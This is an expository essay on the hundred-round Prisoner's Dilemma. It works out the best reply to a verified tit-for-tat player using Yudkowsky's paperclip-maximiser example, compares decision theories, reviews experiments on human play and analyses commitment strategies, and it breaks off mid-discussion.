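# Cooperation with a verifiable tit-for-tat player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length

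## A hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, and yet both do worse when both turn than when neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher came up with it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as Haret recounts in *Tomorrow & Tomorrow & Tomorrow* (2023). They wanted to show that the Nash equilibrium sometimes makes strange predictions. (A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only its own.)

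The usual illustration involves two suspects. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold Tanya and Cinque in separate cells for a bank robbery, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, each gets only a light sentence. Each cares much more about personal freedom than about the accomplice, so each does better to confess, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Flood and Dresher did little to publicise the puzzle, but an older edition of the encyclopedia entry cites an estimate that more than a thousand articles about it appeared in the 1960s and 1970s.

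Each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses), which gives four possible payoffs. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Repeated play also requires 2R > T + S, because otherwise two players could do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round. The values T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 satisfy both conditions. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

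| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a move can reward or punish what the other did earlier. In the first trial at RAND, the same two players played 100 rounds and both cooperated in 60 of them, which seems to contradict the equilibrium prediction. According to Haret, John Nash replied that the 100 rounds formed one longer game rather than 100 separate tests of the one-round game. A strategy in the longer game specifies a move for every possible history of play.

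The best-known plan of this sort is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in round 1 and then copies the other player's previous move. An article in Inference credits it to Anatol Rapoport and writes it as four numbers, (1, 0, 1, 0). These are the probabilities of cooperating after both players cooperated, after only the other player defected, after only oneself defected, and after both defected. None of them depends on the round number, so a player who follows the rule to the letter treats round 100 like round 50. This version, which makes no exception for the end, is called "naive tit-for-tat".

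### Lives against paperclips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, argued in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) that the two prisoners are a bad illustration because most people do not prefer walking free while a silent partner serves three years. They feel some loyalty or pity, and if those feelings count, mutual cooperation may rank above successful betrayal, in which case the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. A reader who teaches game theory answered that the numbers in the table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including the partner's fate, and that students keep misunderstanding this. Yudkowsky did not dispute the definition, but complained that a story about prison years or dollars doesn't make it clear. Another reader showed that if both players give the other's outcome the same weight as their own, they both assign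 the same value to each outcome, so no table of outcomes can produce the dilemma's payoffs.

So Yudkowsky looked for an opponent that had nothing in common with humans. In his example, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. To produce it, humanity needs the help of a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe and can make them from the same substance. Each side gets one chance to seize extra substance, but seizing destroys some of it. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, in billions of lives for humanity and in single paperclips for the maximiser. Most readers will feel that humanity should take the 3 billion lives if it can. The maximiser feels nothing when betrayed, and because it does not care about paperclips in our universe, humanity cannot bargain by offering to make some here or threatening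 to destroy them.

The next day, 4 September 2008, Yudkowsky posted a sequel for everyone who had concluded that humanity should defect. The same two parties now play exactly 100 times instead of once, and both know it. The payoffs keep the pattern 3, 2, 1, 0, but the human payoffs are now in millions of lives per round. Readers' sums in *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2012 re-discussion of the post, confirm the pattern. If both sides always cooperated, they would save 200 million people and make 200 paperclips, compared with 100 million people and 100 paperclips if both always defected. Yudkowsky asked whether his readers really believed that the rational course for both parties was to defect 100 times in a row.

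### From round 100 back to round 1

Classical game theory does give that answer by backward induction, which means solving a game from its last round to its first and treating play in later rounds as already settled.

In round 100, neither player can reward or punish the other later, so only the payoffs in the table matter. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players defect.

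In round 99 both players can foresee that round 100 will bring each of them 1, whatever they do now. The possible totals for the two rounds are therefore 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of the table's 3, 2, 1 and 0. Adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change which move is better, so defection is again better against either move. In round 98 the amount to add is 2. In general, in round k of a game of N rounds, the remaining rounds are worth (N − k)P to each player regardless of the present move, so each round is a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a constant added to every payoff. The same reasoning applies all the way back to round 1, so both players always defect and each ends with 100 instead of the 200 they could have had by cooperating throughout.

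In any Nash equilibrium of the 100-round game, both players defect in every round, so the result does not depend on solving the game in this order. Suppose someone did cooperate, and consider the last round in which this happens. A player who cooperates in that round could defect instead and gain a point at once. Every later round was going to be mutual defection, worth 1 to each player, and by defecting to the end this player still gets at least 1 per round. Switching therefore raises the player's total, so the strategies were not in equilibrium. Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium because either player could defect in round 100 and get 3 instead of 2.

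Backward induction requires strong assumptions about what the players know. To defect in round 100, a player needs only to be rational and to know that the round is the last. In round 99 it must also know that the other player is rational, or it could not count on defection in round 100. In round 98 it must also know that the other player knows that it is rational. By round 1 the argument needs 99 such layers of knowledge. Game theorists usually grant them all at once by assuming common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. They also assume common knowledge of the game's length. The LessWrong discussion *How do we really escape prisoners dilemmas* includes a case where this second assumption fails. One player is sure that the game will not last a trillion rounds, the other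 is sure only that it will not last two trillion, and it is no longer clear that the two can agree on a round from which to start reasoning backwards.

The same discussion contains the claim that the proof fails as soon as any of these certainties drops below 100 per cent. That is correct, but it does not show that cooperation is the better move. Defection may still be better if the doubt about the other player's rationality is only one in a billion. The answer depends on the size of the doubt and on what kind of player the other might be if not rational.

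There is also an old worry that the assumptions may be inconsistent. The theory rules out cooperation in round 1, so a player who sees the other cooperate then must revise its opinion of whom it is facing. When someone raised this under the 2008 post, a commenter named Allan Crossman conceded that a perfectly rational agent might cooperate for this reason. He also suggested starting with a probability of 0.999 that the other side defects in round 1 and multiplying by another 0.999 for each further layer of "he knows that I know", which makes the probability as low as one likes with enough layers. Crossman himself asked whether this was nonsense. The calculation is nonsense, because a further layer of knowledge is not a further independent chance of cooperation, but I think more of the hunch behind it, that a small doubt may grow when each side reasons about the other's doubt.

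Some participants in the 2012 thread held that a 100-round game is simply a 99-round game followed by a one-shot dilemma. Another objected in *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that this holds only for a player who is completely sure that the opponent's move in round 100 does not depend on earlier moves. A player can be sure of this against another classical game theorist, but a naive tit-for-tat player's move in round 100 is by definition a copy of the responder's move in round 99. The responder is the rational side, which learns or guesses the other's strategy and replies to it. Against tit-for-tat, the induction therefore fails at its second step, provided that the responder knows what it is playing against.

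### The proposal to let the maximiser check

Crossman concluded that humans would probably do best if they were so obviously naive that the maximiser could verify they were playing naive tit-for-tat, "including on the last round". It would then cooperate for 99 rounds. But he did not see how a maximiser in another universe could verify this.

Much depends on the words "including on the last round". Suppose humanity plays tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and always defects in the 100th, and the maximiser knows this. The maximiser's move in round 99 then can't affect what humanity does in round 100, so the backward argument can start again from there. The maximiser therefore has to establish both that humanity returns cooperation for cooperation and that it will still do so in the last round, when defecting would save another million lives and could not be punished afterwards.

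Crossman's forecast covers the first 99 rounds but not the 100th. It leaves open what the responder should do in that last round, having verified that the tit-for-tat player will copy the responder's 99th move. The tit-for-tat player's own last move is a separate problem. By round 100, the responder's belief has already produced whatever cooperation it will produce, so a tit-for-tat player that is still free to choose may see no reason to keep its word. If it will not keep its word, the responder may never have verified anything.

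Yudkowsky's setting also raises the question of what either side should do when no verification is possible. Readers had noticed the problem a day earlier in the comments on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*. One asked how humanity and such an alien mind could credibly commit to cooperating, and another replied that Yudkowsky had probably ruled this out deliberately by specifying that the two had never met before and never would again. Yudkowsky made his own cooperation depend on how the maximiser reasons about being predicted, not on any inspection of it.

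Crossman proposes one-way verification, in which the maximiser reads us but we do not read it. Mutual verification, in which each side can read the other and base its move on what it reads, is a different problem, and an answer to one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Verified, announced and inferred strategies

To verify a strategy is to establish, before play, which strategy the other player will carry out. Knowing the player's present intentions is not enough, because a player can sincerely hold a plan and still drop it in round 100. The player must be committed to the strategy, meaning unable to abandon it later. The other player must also be able to confirm the commitment. If humanity bound itself to naive tit-for-tat but could not show this to a maximiser in another universe, the maximiser would have no more reason to cooperate than if humanity had done nothing.

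For a commitment to influence the responder, the responder must also learn of it before fixing its own strategy. A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that if both players bind themselves at the same moment, neither knowing what the other has chosen, then neither can respond to the other's commitment and the position is the same as if there had been none.

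Announcing a strategy is much weaker than precommitting to it. Another exchange in the same thread included the reminder that "Publicly announcing is not actually precommitting", followed by a question: if the maximiser declared that it would play tit-for-tat and defect only in the last round, how long would you really cooperate? A player gives up nothing by declaring naive tit-for-tat. A sincere player would declare it, but so would one that planned to defect at the end, or from the start, if it expected the other side to believe it, so the responder cannot tell these players apart from the declaration alone.

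It is unclear whether the two sides can exchange words. Crossman asked Yudkowsky how much communication the problem allowed, and noted that in its purest form the moves are the only messages. The responder would then have to infer the other player's strategy from past play, but different strategies can produce the same record. If both sides have cooperated for 99 rounds, the other player could be using naive tit-for-tat, cooperating unconditionally, or following a strategy that would have defected forever after a single betrayal. It could also be a mimic, a player that copies tit-for-tat for as long as this benefits it and then defects.

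The responder can test the other player by defecting once in the middle of the game and then returning to cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, it scores 3 and then 0 over those two rounds, one point less than the 4 it would have earned by cooperating in both. It learns whether the other player retaliates and whether it forgives, but almost nothing about what that player will do in round 100, because a mimic that expects to profit from many more rounds of cooperation will also retaliate and forgive.

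## The best reply to a tit-for-tat player whose strategy is known

Once the responder has verified that the other player will follow naive tit-for-tat in every round, it knows the rule that produces that player's moves and faces an ordinary planning problem. It no longer has to work out what a rational opponent would do or expect. A car owner who will scrap the car on a known date faces a similar problem when deciding each year whether to have it serviced. Each service costs money now and brings a benefit the following year, so the owner skips the service in the final year.

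The responder's previous move is the only part of the history that affects future play, because tit-for-tat copies that move and ignores everything earlier. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) calls rules like this "one-memory strategies" and relies on Press and Dyson's 2012 proof that a player facing an opponent with a longer memory gets the same score as it would against some opponent whose memory is as short as its own.

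### Working back from round 100

The responder is in good standing if it cooperated in the previous round and in bad standing if it defected. It starts round 1 in good standing because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation. G(k) is the most the responder can earn from round k to the end if it enters round k in good standing, and B(k) is the most it can earn if it enters in bad standing.

In good standing the responder meets cooperation, so it earns R by cooperating and T by defecting. In bad standing it meets defection and earns S or P. Its move also fixes its standing in the next round. This gives two equations:

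G(k) = max[R + G(k+1), T + B(k+1)]

B(k) = max[S + G(k+1), P + B(k+1)]

The left-hand entry in each bracket is the value of cooperating and the right-hand entry is the value of defecting. After round N there is nothing left to earn, so G(N+1) and B(N+1) are both 0. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the last three rounds look like this:

| Round | Standing | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better move |
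|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | good | 2 | 3 | defect |
| 100 | bad | 0 | 1 | defect |
| 99 | good | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | cooperate |
| 99 | bad | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | cooperate |
| 98 | good | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | cooperate |
| 98 | bad | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | cooperate |

In round 100, good standing is worth 3 and bad standing is worth 1. The values are 5 and 3 in round 99, and 7 and 5 in round 98. Good standing is worth 2 more than bad standing in these and all earlier rounds, while defecting gains only 1 immediately. The responder should therefore cooperate in rounds 1 to 99 and defect in round 100.

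Backward induction still gives the best reply, but the conclusion differs from the one for two rational players because the tit-for-tat player's later moves depend on what the responder does.

The result holds for any payoffs with R > P and 2R > T + S. A responder in good standing should cooperate in round k whenever G(k+1) − B(k+1) is larger than T − R, meaning that good standing in the next round is worth more than the immediate gain from defecting. In round N the responder will defect whatever its standing, collecting T if its standing is good and P if it is bad, so good standing there is worth T − P. This is larger than T − R because R > P, so a responder in good standing cooperates in round N − 1.

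For earlier rounds we need to know what bad standing costs. A responder that enters round k in bad standing can cooperate immediately. It then earns S where a responder in good standing would have earned R, and after that the two are level, so the cost is R − S. Alternatively it can defect, which costs it R − P in this round and leaves it in bad standing for the next. It will choose the cheaper course:

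G(k) − B(k) = min[R − S, R − P + G(k+1) − B(k+1)]

Both entries are larger than T − R. The left-hand entry is larger because 2R > T + S. The right-hand entry is larger because R − P is positive and the difference for the following round exceeds T − R. The same argument therefore applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

The two conditions rule out different ways of exploiting tit-for-tat. If R were no greater than P, the responder would lose nothing by settling into mutual defection. If 2R were less than T + S, it could do better by alternating between defection and cooperation, earning T and then S. Counting back from the last round, the second condition first matters in round N − 2, because a responder that defects needs one round to restore tit-for-tat's cooperation and another to benefit from it.

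In a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill and Rose each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Each can give their cap away or keep it. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Giving always loses a player 1, and receiving always gains 2. Against a tit-for-tat player, giving a cap in one round brings a cap in the next, so the responder gives up 1 to get 2, and can do this 99 times. In round 100 it would give up 1 and get nothing back.

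### What each side ends with

The responder earns 2 in each of the first 99 rounds and 3 in the last, which makes 201. The tit-for-tat player earns 2 in each of the first 99 rounds and 0 in the last, which makes 198. For comparison, these are the totals for some other plans against the same player:

| Responder's plan | Responder's total | Tit-for-tat player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect | 201 | 198 |
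| Cooperate in all 100 rounds | 200 | 200 |
| Cooperate for 98 rounds, then defect twice | 200 | 197 |
| Defect in odd rounds, cooperate in even rounds | 150 | 150 |
| Defect in all 100 rounds | 102 | 99 |

If both players defected in every round, each would end with 100.

So Crossman was right that the maximiser would cooperate for 99 rounds. It would end with 201 paperclips, and humanity would save 198 million lives. Because the maximiser defects in the final round, it gains one extra paperclip and humanity saves two million fewer lives, but humanity still saves 98 million more than it would under mutual defection.

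The best reply scores only one point more than full cooperation, and it requires counting rounds, which a one-memory strategy cannot do. The best deterministic one-memory strategy against tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, which scores 200 points.

The responder also needs to know much less than the players in the argument for constant defection. It has to know the tit-for-tat rule, the payoffs and the length of the game. It doesn't have to believe that the other player is rational, and the other player's beliefs about the responder make no difference.

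### Why three decision theories agree about round 100

Decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate an act that is evidence of something it does not cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises causal decision theory as recommending the act with the best causal effect, and evidential decision theory as recommending the act with the best news value. Functional decision theory recommends choosing the way one would like all instances of one's decision function to behave. These instances may include a copy of the agent or an accurate model of it in someone else's head.

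Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates in round 100 if the responder cooperates, and b the probability that it cooperates if the responder defects. The responder's expected payoff is 2a from cooperating and 3b + (1 − b) from defecting, so cooperating is better only if a − b is greater than ½. The three theories share this calculation but differ in how a and b are worked out.

Causal decision theory disagrees with evidential and functional decision theory when the other player is a psychological twin, who reasons in exactly the same way but sits in a separate room. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a causal decision theorist defects because her act has no effect on the twin, which makes a and b equal. Evidential and functional decision theorists cooperate because they set a at 1 and b at 0. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*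 (2020) considers two players whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated, so that a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. The difference of 0.6 is still enough for cooperation at the payoffs used here. A match of 75 per cent would leave a functional decision theorist indifferent.

Against a fixed tit-for-tat program, however, a and b are both 1 under all three theories. The responder cooperated in round 99, so the program will cooperate in round 100 whatever the responder does in that round. For a causal decision theorist, defecting therefore gains a point and loses nothing later. An evidential decision theorist already knows that it cooperated in round 99, so its move in round 100 gives it no further evidence about what the program will do.

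Tit-for-tat repeats the responder's move from the previous round, so responders who cooperated in round 99 meet a cooperative move in round 100 whether they then cooperate or defect. This holds even though the two players have made identical moves for 99 rounds, which may make the evidential case look less clear.

A functional decision theorist would cooperate if the program were running the theorist's own decision procedure or predicting its output, but a program that copies an earlier move does neither. Accordingly, in the 2020 paper, a functional agent stops cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that does not share its decision function.

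In rounds 1 to 99 the theories agree for a different reason, which is that the responder's move causes the program's next move. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory gives the same advice as the other two in settings where events correlate with the agent's action if and only if the action causes them. The responder is in such a setting throughout the game, so getting the responder to cooperate in round 100 requires changing something about the situation.

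### If the other player predicted full cooperation

Suppose the other player is good at predicting the responder, and adopted tit-for-tat only because it predicted that the responder would cooperate in all 100 rounds. If it had predicted a defection in the last round, it would have defected in every round.

This case has the structure of the transparent Newcomb problem. MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent in front of two transparent boxes, one of which contains a thousand dollars. The other contains a million only if a predictor expected the agent to take that box alone on seeing the million. Suppose the agent sees the million. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because taking the thousand can't make the million disappear. An evidential decision theorist also takes both, because the choice gives no new evidence about contents the agent can already see. A functional decision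 theorist takes only the million.

The functional theorist makes this last choice because they evaluate a rule for deciding without first taking the observed million as given. Philosophers call this property updatelessness. MacDermott and colleagues point out that updatelessness alone explains this choice, and that an updateless version of causal decision theory would also leave the thousand dollars.

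A responder who has verified tit-for-tat is like the agent who can see the million in Newcomb's problem. A causal or evidential decision theorist defects in round 100 and expects 201 instead of 200. But an accurate predictor would not have adopted tit-for-tat against such a responder, and the responder would have ended with 100. Functional decision theorists cooperate in every round because the rule of cooperating to the end leads to 200, while the rule of defecting at the end leads to 100.

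Cooperating to the end is the better rule even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than chance. Let q be the probability that the predictor is correct, whichever rule the responder follows, and assume that the responder always defects against constant defection. A responder that cooperates to the end with tit-for-tat has an expected payoff of 200q + 100(1 − q). One that defects in the last round has an expected payoff of 100q + 201(1 − q). The cooperative rule is better when q exceeds 101/201, or about 50.2 per cent.

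Defenders of causal decision theory reply that a predictor of this kind rewards irrationality. By round 100 the tit-for-tat program is already running, and giving up a point can't cause it to have been adopted. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar complaint about the original Newcomb problem, in which the agent can't see into the second box. They say the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides, so anyone can get the reward by predictably taking one box. They add that a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction. A responder that follows causal decision theory would likewise bind itself to cooperate in round 100 if it could do so before the other player chose its strategy. The theories agree that this commitment is worth making but differ on whether a responder that never made it should act as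 if it had.

The prediction changes a responder's reasoning only if the responder evaluates whole rules instead of its present options. It does not change the payoffs or the number of rounds.

Crossman's proposal is not a case of this kind. Humanity gets 198 million lives from tit-for-tat even if the maximiser defects in round 100, and only 100 million from mutual defection. It therefore has a good reason to adopt tit-for-tat whatever it predicts about the last round, so the maximiser can't infer from the strategy that humanity was counting on its last move. Humanity could try to make its choice depend on that move, but it would have to be willing to give up 98 million lives to gain two million more.

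### If the last move affects something the responder values

The remaining cases change the game itself by giving the responder a benefit from cooperating in round 100 that the original payoffs or number of rounds don't include.

The simplest case is a responder that values the other player's payoff. If it gives each of the other player's points a weight w relative to its own, then in round 100 it values mutual cooperation at 2 + 2w and successful defection at 3, so it prefers to cooperate when w is greater than ½. With such a weight it would also prefer to cooperate against a defector, since it would value that outcome at 3w and mutual defection at 1 + w. Because it prefers to cooperate whatever the other player does, it is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

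The paperclip maximiser would have to value two million human lives at more than one paperclip, and it gives them no value.

The responder also has a reason to cooperate in round 100, the last round against this opponent, if later partners are watching. Defecting in that round raises its payoff by 1, but each later round that this changes from mutual cooperation to mutual defection lowers its payoff by 1. Defecting is therefore worse than cooperating if the responder expects to lose more than one round of mutual cooperation as a result.

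Later partners might not react this way, though. If they play naive tit-for-tat, they copy only moves made against them and ignore what the responder did to someone else. If they are good at game theory, they may conclude from a single defection in round 100 that the responder follows the best reply, which would make it an excellent partner until their own last round. Watchers can secure cooperation in the last round only if they punish defection against others even when it tells them little about how the responder will treat them, and humanity and the maximiser have no such watchers.

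Uncertainty about when the game will end makes the most difference, because it can remove the last-round defection. Suppose the game continues with probability δ after every round. Cooperating still lowers the responder's payoff by 1 now, and it raises the payoff by 2 in the next round if there is one, so the expected later gain is 2δ. If δ is greater than ½, the responder should cooperate in every round, since the chance of continuing is always the same. It will therefore cooperate even in the round that turns out to be the last.

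A known upper limit on the number of rounds does not change this. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the responder to a tit-for-tat player stops cooperating only when the probability of another round falls below ½, which may happen long before the limit or only on reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument, apparently due to Kavka, that between two rational players such a limit is enough to start the reasoning that leads to constant defection. Its example is a shopkeeper and a customer who can be certain they will not do business more than a trillion times.

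### How people reply to a robot with a known strategy

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) tested whether people find the best reply when they know the other player's strategy but not when the game will end. Subjects played against a computer program that used grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The researchers explained this rule, made subjects pass a quiz on it, and showed them the program's upcoming move before they chose their own. In experiments that Roth and Murnighan published in 1978 and 1983, people had played against an experimenter using tit-for-tat or grim trigger without being told which.

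The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15 points, each worth one US cent in the games selected for payment. Against this program, a subject who always cooperates can expect 75/(1 − δ) points. One who defects from the start gets 120 in the first round and 30 in any later ones, for an expected total of 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal when δ is 0.5. Subjects knew δ and it stayed constant during a game, so they should have cooperated in every round when it was above 0.5 and defected in every round when it was below.

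Each subject played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. In the original sessions the values were 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7, so the best plan was to cooperate throughout 8 games and defect throughout the other 16. The researchers ran these sessions online with 100 students from the University of California, Irvine, and 149 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. After referees questioned the robustness of the results, the researchers added 101 students who played in person, with values of δ up to 0.85 and therefore longer games.

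| | Students online | Mechanical Turk workers | Students in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects who made the best choice every time | 2 of 100 | 1 of 149 | 3 of 101 |
| Subjects who did so at least about 95 per cent of the time | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Subjects who cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game | 52% | 54% | about 60% |

Perfect play was hard to achieve, because it required 48 correct choices in the original sessions and 99 in the later ones. Across individual choices, the online students made the best choice about 65 per cent of the time and the Mechanical Turk workers about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Of the students in the longer games, 86 per cent would have done better by ignoring δ and cooperating in every round.

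Knowing the strategy helped players respond much more strongly to how long the game was likely to last. Among the online students, cooperation in the first round rose from about 10 per cent when δ was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. Using estimates from earlier experiments in which people played each other, Duffy and colleagues calculate that the same change would have raised cooperation among inexperienced players only from 45.5 to 56 per cent. Players who knew the strategy made most of their first-round mistakes where the right answer was least obvious. When δ was 0.4, over half of the subjects in both original samples cooperated in the first round, although defecting was better.

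Cooperating after defecting is harder to explain, because the program never cooperates again after a defection, so subjects gained nothing by it. Some subjects may have been checking that the program worked as described, or may have pressed the wrong button. But about a quarter of the online students did it in at least 3 of the 13 games that lasted long enough to allow it. Subjects with higher scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people think past a tempting wrong answer, made this mistake less often and earned more.

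Another common error was to cooperate for a while and then defect in the hope that the current round was the last. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing, and they had not expected it when they registered the experiment. The pattern appeared at least once for 78 per cent of the online students and 69 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers, although some cases were probably ordinary mistakes. One student in the in-person sessions cooperated for five rounds of a game with δ at 0.85 and then began to defect. The game lasted 15 rounds, and the student earned 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

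According to the paper, the best reply to a grim trigger player in a game of known length is to time the end, cooperating until the last round and defecting there, just as it is against tit-for-tat. The subjects seem to have understood this logic and applied it to games in which no round was certain to be the last. Practice did not correct this mistake, and the share of games in which the online students timed the end rose from 10 per cent in the first half of the session to 14 per cent in the second.

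These numbers do not carry over directly to a tit-for-tat opponent. Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger because cooperating after a defection is always a mistake against grim trigger, but can be the right move against tit-for-tat because it restores cooperation. With their payoffs and a δ of 0.67 or 0.7, alternating between defection and cooperation would have earned slightly more on average against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation. Switching between the two moves would therefore have looked less like a mistake against tit-for-tat.

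The habit of defecting too early could well carry over, but it would do limited damage in the 100-round game. A responder that starts defecting in round 91 and never stops ends with 192 points instead of 201, and the tit-for-tat player ends with 189 instead of 198. Both scores are still far above the 100 points each player would get if both always defected.

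## What the tit-for-tat player gains by being known, and whether it would keep its last move

The tit-for-tat player ends with 198 points against a responder who has verified that it plays naive tit-for-tat. In round 100 it cooperates while the responder defects, so it gets 0 points instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. Promising this in advance may seem pointless, since the promise does not stop the responder from defecting in that round.

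Being known to follow tit-for-tat in round 100 benefits the player in round 99. If the responder instead knows that the player will defect in round 100 whatever happens, the responder defects in round 99 as well as in round 100. The player then gets 2 in each of the first 98 rounds, 0 in round 99 and 1 in round 100, for a total of 197.

If the player plans to defect in the last k rounds, the responder faces tit-for-tat for only N − k rounds. It cooperates for N − 1 − k rounds and defects from then on, and the player's total is

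(N − 1 − k)R + S + kP.

Each further round of planned defection replaces an R with a P, so the player and the responder each lose R − P, or 1 point here. A player that planned to defect in the last 50 rounds would end with 148 points and its responder with 151.

The losses are this small only because the player is committed to tit-for-tat in all the other rounds. If it were free to choose every move, and both sides knew this, its total would fall to 100 by backward induction. Binding only the last move would help little. In round 99 the responder would cooperate, because it would give up 1 point in that round and gain 2 in the next. The player, still free in round 99, would defect, because its move in round 100 depends only on what the responder does. Each side would score 3 in one of those two rounds and 0 in the other. Nothing they did earlier could change this, so both would defect in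 the first 98 rounds and end with 101 each.

### Commitments that pay better than tit-for-tat

If the player can commit to any program and the responder can verify it, tit-for-tat is not the best choice. The player can do better just by defecting in round 1 and following tit-for-tat from round 2. The responder still cooperates in round 1, because this secures the player's cooperation in round 2. Each side then ends with 199 points, one more than the player gets from naive tit-for-tat.

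Adding more opening defections to tit-for-tat does not get the responder to cooperate throughout them. Each tit-for-tat move depends only on the previous round, so of those rounds the responder would cooperate only in the last, just before the copying begins. To get cooperation in all of them, the player must make its later moves depend on everything the responder has done. For example, a program could defect in rounds 1 to 50 and cooperate in rounds 51 to 100, but defect for the rest of the game if the responder ever defects.

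A responder that cooperates until round 99 gets nothing in the first 50 rounds, 2 in each of the next 49 and 3 for defecting in round 100. That makes 101. If it defects earlier, it does best to keep defecting, with these results:

| Round in which the responder first defects | Responder's total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 51 |
| 51 | 52 |
| 99 | 100 |
| 100 | 101 |

The totals fall steadily from round 1 to round 50 and rise steadily from round 51 to round 100, so no other date does better. The responder therefore accepts 50 rounds of defection to gain one point. The player gets 3 points in each of those rounds, 2 in each of the next 49 and 0 in the last, for a total of 248.

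Each opening defection raises the player's total by T − R = 1 and lowers the responder's by R − S = 2. If the player opened with 51 defections, the responder could get only 99 by accepting them, so it would defect from the start and both would end with 100.

No other program without random moves can earn more than 248 from a responder that makes its best reply. This limit comes from adding half the responder's points to the player's. The sum for a single round is 3 if the responder cooperates and 1.5 if it defects, whatever the player does. The responder always defects in round 100, so the sum for the whole game is at most 99 × 3 + 1.5 = 298.5. The responder can get at least 100 points by always defecting, so its best reply contributes at least 50 to the sum. That leaves at most 248.5 for the player, or 248 because scores are whole numbers.

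The order of the two halves matters because if the program cooperated first and defected later, the responder would collect 100 points in the first 50 rounds and then have little reason to accept being defected against. The responder therefore has to cooperate first and be rewarded afterwards, so it must be very sure of the program. If the program defected in all 100 rounds, the responder would find out in round 51 and end with 49 points instead of 100. Risking 51 points to gain 1 makes sense only if the responder is more than 98 per cent sure that the program will cooperate in the second half. A responder that wrongly trusts a supposed tit-for-tat player loses only one point, in round 1, and then knows its mistake.

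A responder may also refuse on principle, as in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* quotes the conclusion Press and Dyson drew from their 2012 work on memory-one strategies, that the repeated dilemma becomes an ultimatum game once a player has a theory of the opponent's mind. Here the responder loses 1 point by refusing, and the player loses 148. If the responder could show beforehand that it would refuse any such program, the player would do better to offer something fairer. If both sides bind themselves to the 50-round program at the same time, each treats the other's first move as a breach and both defect to the end.

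### When both sides can commit before play

*Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Faíña-Medín, García-Jurado and Méndez-Naya, 1998) adds one round before the game in which both players may publicly and enforceably commit to a subset of their strategies. They choose simultaneously, and neither can make its commitment conditional on the other's. The paper proves that if enough rounds follow, the players have an incentive to restrict themselves, and there is a symmetric subgame perfect equilibrium in which both then cooperate to the end. Subgame perfect means that the equilibrium does not rely on threats a player would have no reason to carry out.

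Simultaneous commitments can work here because they are public before play begins and each player may keep more than one strategy. Briata (2010) recounts in *Unilateral Commitments* that commitments achieve much less if players must either commit to a single action or keep all their options, as in Thomas Schelling's 1960 model.

The following example, which uses the payoffs given here but is not from the 1998 paper, shows why keeping a second strategy can help. Each player gives up all but two strategies. Both strategies start by cooperating and respond to any defection by defecting for the rest of the game. One never defects first, while the other defects in round 99 even if nobody has defected before. A player that reaches round 100 without a defection on either side therefore has to cooperate.

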